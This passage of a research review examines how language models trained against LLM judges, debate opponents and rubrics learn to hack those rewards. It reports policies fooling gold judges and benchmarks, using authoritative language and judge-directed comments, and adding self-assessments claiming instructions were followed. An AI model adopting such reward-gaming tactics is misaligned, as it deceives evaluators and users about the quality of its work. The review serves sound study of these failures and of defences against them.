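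Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with all the results needed to show that a bias had gone. With five, true performance fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in the team's own re-tests. Three of the team had helped to develop one of those two methods, which did well with four reward models and badly with a fifth. Another 12 improved the trained model's results, but too few other features were reported to rule out a shift in bias. Studies of the remaining 13 hadn't isolated the correction's effect on a trained model. Many of these methods may work, but their published results can't confirm it.

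### Answers that need to be long

Length adjustments can also penalize answers for including what the reader needs. A proof, a set of instructions or a comparison of several treatments may have to be long, and a correction that makes reward independent of length treats the necessary detail as padding. Lamparth and colleagues cite tests by Yuyan Bu and colleagues of two methods, balancing the lengths of the training answers and separating length with a second head. Both lowered overall accuracy, and on questions where people preferred the longer answer, both more than doubled the reward model's failure rate.

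Zhao and colleagues reply that some loss of accuracy on such questions is a good sign. Their own method also did worse on pairs where the longer answer was better, but it improved on the rest. The longer answer was better in 58% of their test pairs, so a judge that always picked it would be right on all of those pairs and 58% of the time overall, without reading the answers. A reward model that stops relying on length has to lose some accuracy that came only from favoring longer answers.

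The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that all the lost points were undeserved. Overall accuracy also fell slightly, and a reward model that had stopped rewarding useful detail would produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to check whether the longer answers it now rejects contained more of the information readers needed.

A more direct response is to vary the correction by question. Bu and colleagues kept ODIN's length head and trained a component that sets the head's weight for each question. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 28%, and its answers were about 13% shorter. The comparisons come from a single training run and were judged by an LLM. Olmo 3's developers varied the correction more crudely, by exempting maths and code from their length filter.

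Developers can also test whether a correction is too strong or wrong altogether. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of it, such as a quarter, a half or three quarters, and training a model with each version. If any of these models has higher true quality than a model trained without the correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something readers value, and weakening it won't fix the problem.

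## Changing how the judging is done

Correcting a biased score doesn't change how the judge reads answers. Developers can instead change the judge's task by having it reason before it scores, letting an opponent criticize the answer first, or making it check a list of specific requirements. In the earlier selection formula, these changes aim to raise a, the judge's effective weight on substance, whereas length corrections aim to lower b, its weight on style. Requiring Zhou's judge to commit to its own answer first had the same aim, but an open-ended request has no single answer to compare against.

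### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning with judges that score immediately. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, was the "gold" judge and scored, from 0 to 9, answers to a wide range of requests. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. The non-reasoning judges learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained further with a reward that fell with the square of their error. The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO against these judges and had the gold judge score their answers to 1,000 new requests.

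Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. The training judge's scores climbed towards the maximum, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising as training went on.

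Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this difference. On that test, the largest non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). This fits the warning from Lamparth and colleagues that fixed test sets can't show what a model will learn from a reward.

The high gold scores were misleading too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the policies, they found the same strategy throughout, which misled the judge instead of giving users what they had asked for. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark by comparing answers in pairs. The policy was built on the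 small model Llama-3.1-8B, yet it scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% even after the benchmark's correction for style.

The reasoning judges' apparent success seems to have come from imitating the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, rewarding them only for accurate scores, the gold judge again gave the resulting policies low scores. The judges that imitated the gold judge may also have learned its blind spots, so that whatever fooled these smaller judges also fooled the gold judge. We therefore can't use the gold scores to determine how much the answers improved before the misleading strategy became dominant.

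Longer reasoning made the judges harder to hack. Hacking was worse with judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning than with judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results according to the gold judge. Giving a non-reasoning judge a rubric written by the gold judge for each request raised agreement between the two from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies still hacked the non-reasoning judge.

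### Adding an opponent

Debate gives the judge an argument against each answer before it decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), tested this at Google DeepMind on problems similar to those of the AIME mathematics competition. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution as the solver and then critiques it as the opponent. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct.

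The judge votes eight times. If a share r of the votes goes to the solver, the solver's reward is r and the opponent's is 1 − r. The judge never changes during training and solves only about two thirds of the problems on its own. The researchers kept the true answers hidden and used them as a check.

Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver began to use authoritative language, unjustified shortcuts and comments aimed at the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With an opponent, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

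| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with an opponent | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.74%, compared with 72.63% for training on a judge and 77.30% for training on true answers. It therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on a judge and training on true answers, though the gain is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate reached the higher peak at 99.9%, but they warn that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They rightly consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak, because developers who have no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment.

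Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the opponent influenced the judge by using bold type and capitals and by demanding that the judge reject the solution for a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In most runs the opponent was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended only on turning the judge against the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

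In early experiments without a limit on the length of critiques, the opponent won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then capped the opponent's visible text at 50 to 150 words but let it reason privately at any length. This cap may keep the opponent from explaining a subtle error properly. Users don't see the critiques, because developers discard the opponent after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so the opponent's style matters only if it distorts the solver's reward.

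Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler changes that resemble common choices in revision pipelines, and both did worse than the judge alone. In the first, the judge chose between two solutions. The policy hacked this judge sooner, apparently because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the solver had to write its work as short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower and fell faster.

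Hacking may be easy to learn because one trick works on many problems. The policies trained against a judge kept more of their reward gain on new problems than the policy trained on true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. DPO favours headings over single facts for a similar reason.

#### A critique without training

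A critic can also help a judge label answers without any debate training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), stronger models solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and weaker models judged the solutions. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its own answer without a critic. Adding a critic that was free to agree or disagree improved judging by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The other two pairs showed no clear change.

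In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test for both conditions before they build a pipeline. They can also skip the rebuttals, because almost all of the benefit came from the first critique.

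A fixed critic may not be enough during training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than the judge alone, and the opponent helped only when it trained alongside the solver. A policy can adapt to a critic that never changes, just as it adapts to a judge. Elasky and colleagues' fixed-critic method therefore seems better suited to selecting among finished rewrites than to supplying rewards over many training steps.

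### Rubrics reward what an answer includes

With a rubric, the reward is usually the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each s is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and each w is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for the boiling-water question gives 3 points for the correct temperature, 3 for mentioning lower air pressure, 2 for explaining vapour pressure and 1 for leaving out irrelevant material. A short answer that omits vapour pressure scores 7/9, or 0.78. An answer that covers everything but adds three paragraphs about cooking pasta scores 8/9, or 0.89.

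*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found this imbalance in real rubrics. In a sample of medical and scientific rubrics, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim, or that penalize unwanted content, carried under 9%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

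They trained Qwen2.5-7B on such rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied, and the researchers measured the share that all three rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

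Accurate marking against the rubric didn't make up for what the rubric left out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained policy's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

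The rubric-free ratings also come from language models, which may penalize long answers too heavily. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving throughout. But HealthBench also scores answers mostly on what they contain, so it can't show whether the extra material was worth reading.

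Human experts have found gains from rubric training elsewhere. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of their assessments. They also judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the rubric's criteria, compared with 73.8% for the original model's. Rubric rewards may suit research plans because leaving out a requirement is a serious fault in a plan.

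Training on a rubric can also improve a policy more than training on an overall score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares a policy trained on an LLM judge's overall score with one trained on human-written rubrics. The rubric-trained policy did better on every measure reported. On one benchmark, however, its raw win rate was 4.2 points higher but its length-controlled win rate was only 1.1 points higher, so longer answers may account for much of that advantage.

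Some proposals are meant to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. This should make exploiting any single criterion less rewarding, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric's defects before training starts.

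### Checking requirements with a program

Programs can check some criteria without a judge, as in the reward that Weng and colleagues used, and confident prose does not affect their results. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that relies partly on such programs. A model looks at answers of varying quality, lists the ways they could fail and turns the list into yes-or-no questions. A judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and where a program can also check the item, the pipeline averages the two results.

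The researchers used these scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on IFEval, which is scored by a program, from 77.3 to 78.6, while pairs chosen by a Skywork reward model lowered it to 76.0. But the Skywork pairs led by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, which is judged by an LLM. In early trials, models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. The researchers then added an item to every checklist asking whether the response addressed the request directly, left out unnecessary material, and used a suitable tone.

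Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, gave tools a larger role. Their system, ReVeR, writes each rubric from the request alone, without seeing any answers, and divides it into hard rules and graded principles. The judge can run short programs before it marks each item. The score is

score = (hard rules met) + (sum of principle marks) / (101 × number of principles)

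Each principle gets a mark from 0 to 100, so the second term is always below 1. An answer that meets more of the hard rules therefore always beats one that meets fewer, however polished.

In one example, a user wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Answer A has 16 and answer B has 13. The judge with tools chose A in all six runs. The judge from the Rubric-ARM system only read the answers. It had the same rule in its rubric but chose B every time.

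Liu and Wang then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against ReVeR and against two rubric systems without tools. The first three columns of figures count answers out of 541 on IFEval, and the last gives the failure rate for capitalization rules on another test.

| Reward | Ends with a summary or self-assessment | Claims to have followed the instructions | Opens with a heading or bold line | Capitalization rules broken |
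|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10 | 1 | 17 | 4% |
| Rubric-RM, no tools | 17 | 1 | 58 | 34% |
| Rubric-ARM, no tools | 133 | 56 | 117 | 63% |
| ReVeR | 15 | 2 | 39 | 7% |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 23 | 2 | 43 | 4% |

The policy trained on Rubric-ARM's reward learned to add text saying its own answers were good. It also followed instructions less well, and its IFEval average fell from 77.0 to 73.8. Its Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points, or by 2.5 after a correction for style. Much of the decline in instruction following came from the text it added around its answers. When the IFEval program also accepted answers that passed with the first or last line or the Markdown emphasis removed, the share counted as following every instruction rose from 63.4% to 75.4%.

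Tools probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Rubric-RM also lacked them, yet only 17 of its policy's answers ended with a summary or self-assessment. ReVeR differed from both rivals in scoring answers one at a time and in how it learned to write rubrics. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once. Headings became more common under all four rewards, including ReVeR's, where they more than doubled.

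Liu and Wang found a further trade-off when they trained the rubric writer by rewarding rubrics that favored the preferred answer. The system's accuracy at picking winners rose from 68.1% to 69.1% across 11 tests, but its rubrics became less like those that experts wrote for the same requests. Vague qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit rules such as "write entirely in Spanish". A reviser could satisfy the vaguer criteria by sounding accurate, so developers who tune a rubric system to agree with preferences may end up with fewer of the explicit rules that best resist the influence of style.

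### Cost and open-ended tasks

Reasoning judges need a lot of compute because they write at length about every answer. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight processors each to train a policy and another four to run the judge, and a full run took about 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs made training about six times slower, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers in a group.

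In debate training, only half of each batch improves the solver, and Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. The solver therefore took longer to reach its peak.

A rubric takes less work per answer, because the same rubric can be used for every answer to a request. Marking can still be slow: the checklist pipeline took the average of 25 scores for each item, which made the judge its slowest part, though fewer scores worked almost as well. ReVeR's judge has only 4 billion parameters and can run at most three programs per answer, each for up to three seconds.

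Judging that takes fewer resources is most useful if it works on open-ended requests, but there is less evidence that it does. The debate experiments used maths, code and puzzles, where an opponent can point to a definite mistake. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when no objective answer exists. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by treating a stronger judge's verdicts as the correct answers. But in the experiment with the gold judge, policies fooled a judge far larger than the one they trained against, which shows how this approach can fail.

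Rubrics and reasoning judges already work on open-ended requests, but tools can check only some of the qualities that matter in the answers. In ReVeR's training data, the judge ran a program for 59% of the answers. A model must still judge whether an explanation is clear or a story is vivid, and a policy can exploit that judgment. The growth in headings under ReVeR is consistent with this, because its programs checked for rule-breaking, not for unnecessary formatting.

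### What blind human ratings can add

People can catch faults that language-model judges share. Two large judges and a public benchmark failed to detect the misleading strategy in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers recognised it when they read the answers. Reading 100 answers takes a few hours, so even a developer who makes no other change to the judging can do this.

Measuring an improvement takes more work. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three evaluators compared each of 30 pairs of research reports, one by a rubric-trained model and one by a similar model, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the rubric-trained model on all three dimensions, by the widest margin on factual support. But if n pairs each produce one winner, the margin of error on the win rate is roughly 1/√n, which is 18 percentage points for 30 pairs. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about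 400 pairs. At ten minutes per pair, three evaluators would need a combined 200 hours to compare just two models.

A smaller sample can be enough to check the judge itself. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored some of the same work as an LLM judge. They used the same rubrics, but didn't see the judge's scores or know which model had helped produce the work. The judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher, though the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance. Raters also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can be expected to match them.

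Human ratings are far too slow to replace the judge during training. In a full run, each of Liu and colleagues' policies wrote more than a million answers, and rating one policy's answers at one a minute would take about 20,000 hours. People can therefore mark every item, as they do in the GRE's check-score system, only for small sets of finished answers. Using existing human writing as the standard takes less work. Li and colleagues adjusted their rubrics until expert prose outscored model prose. They took their examples from published papers, so that step needed no new ratings.

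Blind raters can still misjudge substance, as the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often did. Developers who want to know whether rewrites have become more accurate need raters who have a reference answer, or enough time and expertise to check the claims. Either makes each rating more expensive.
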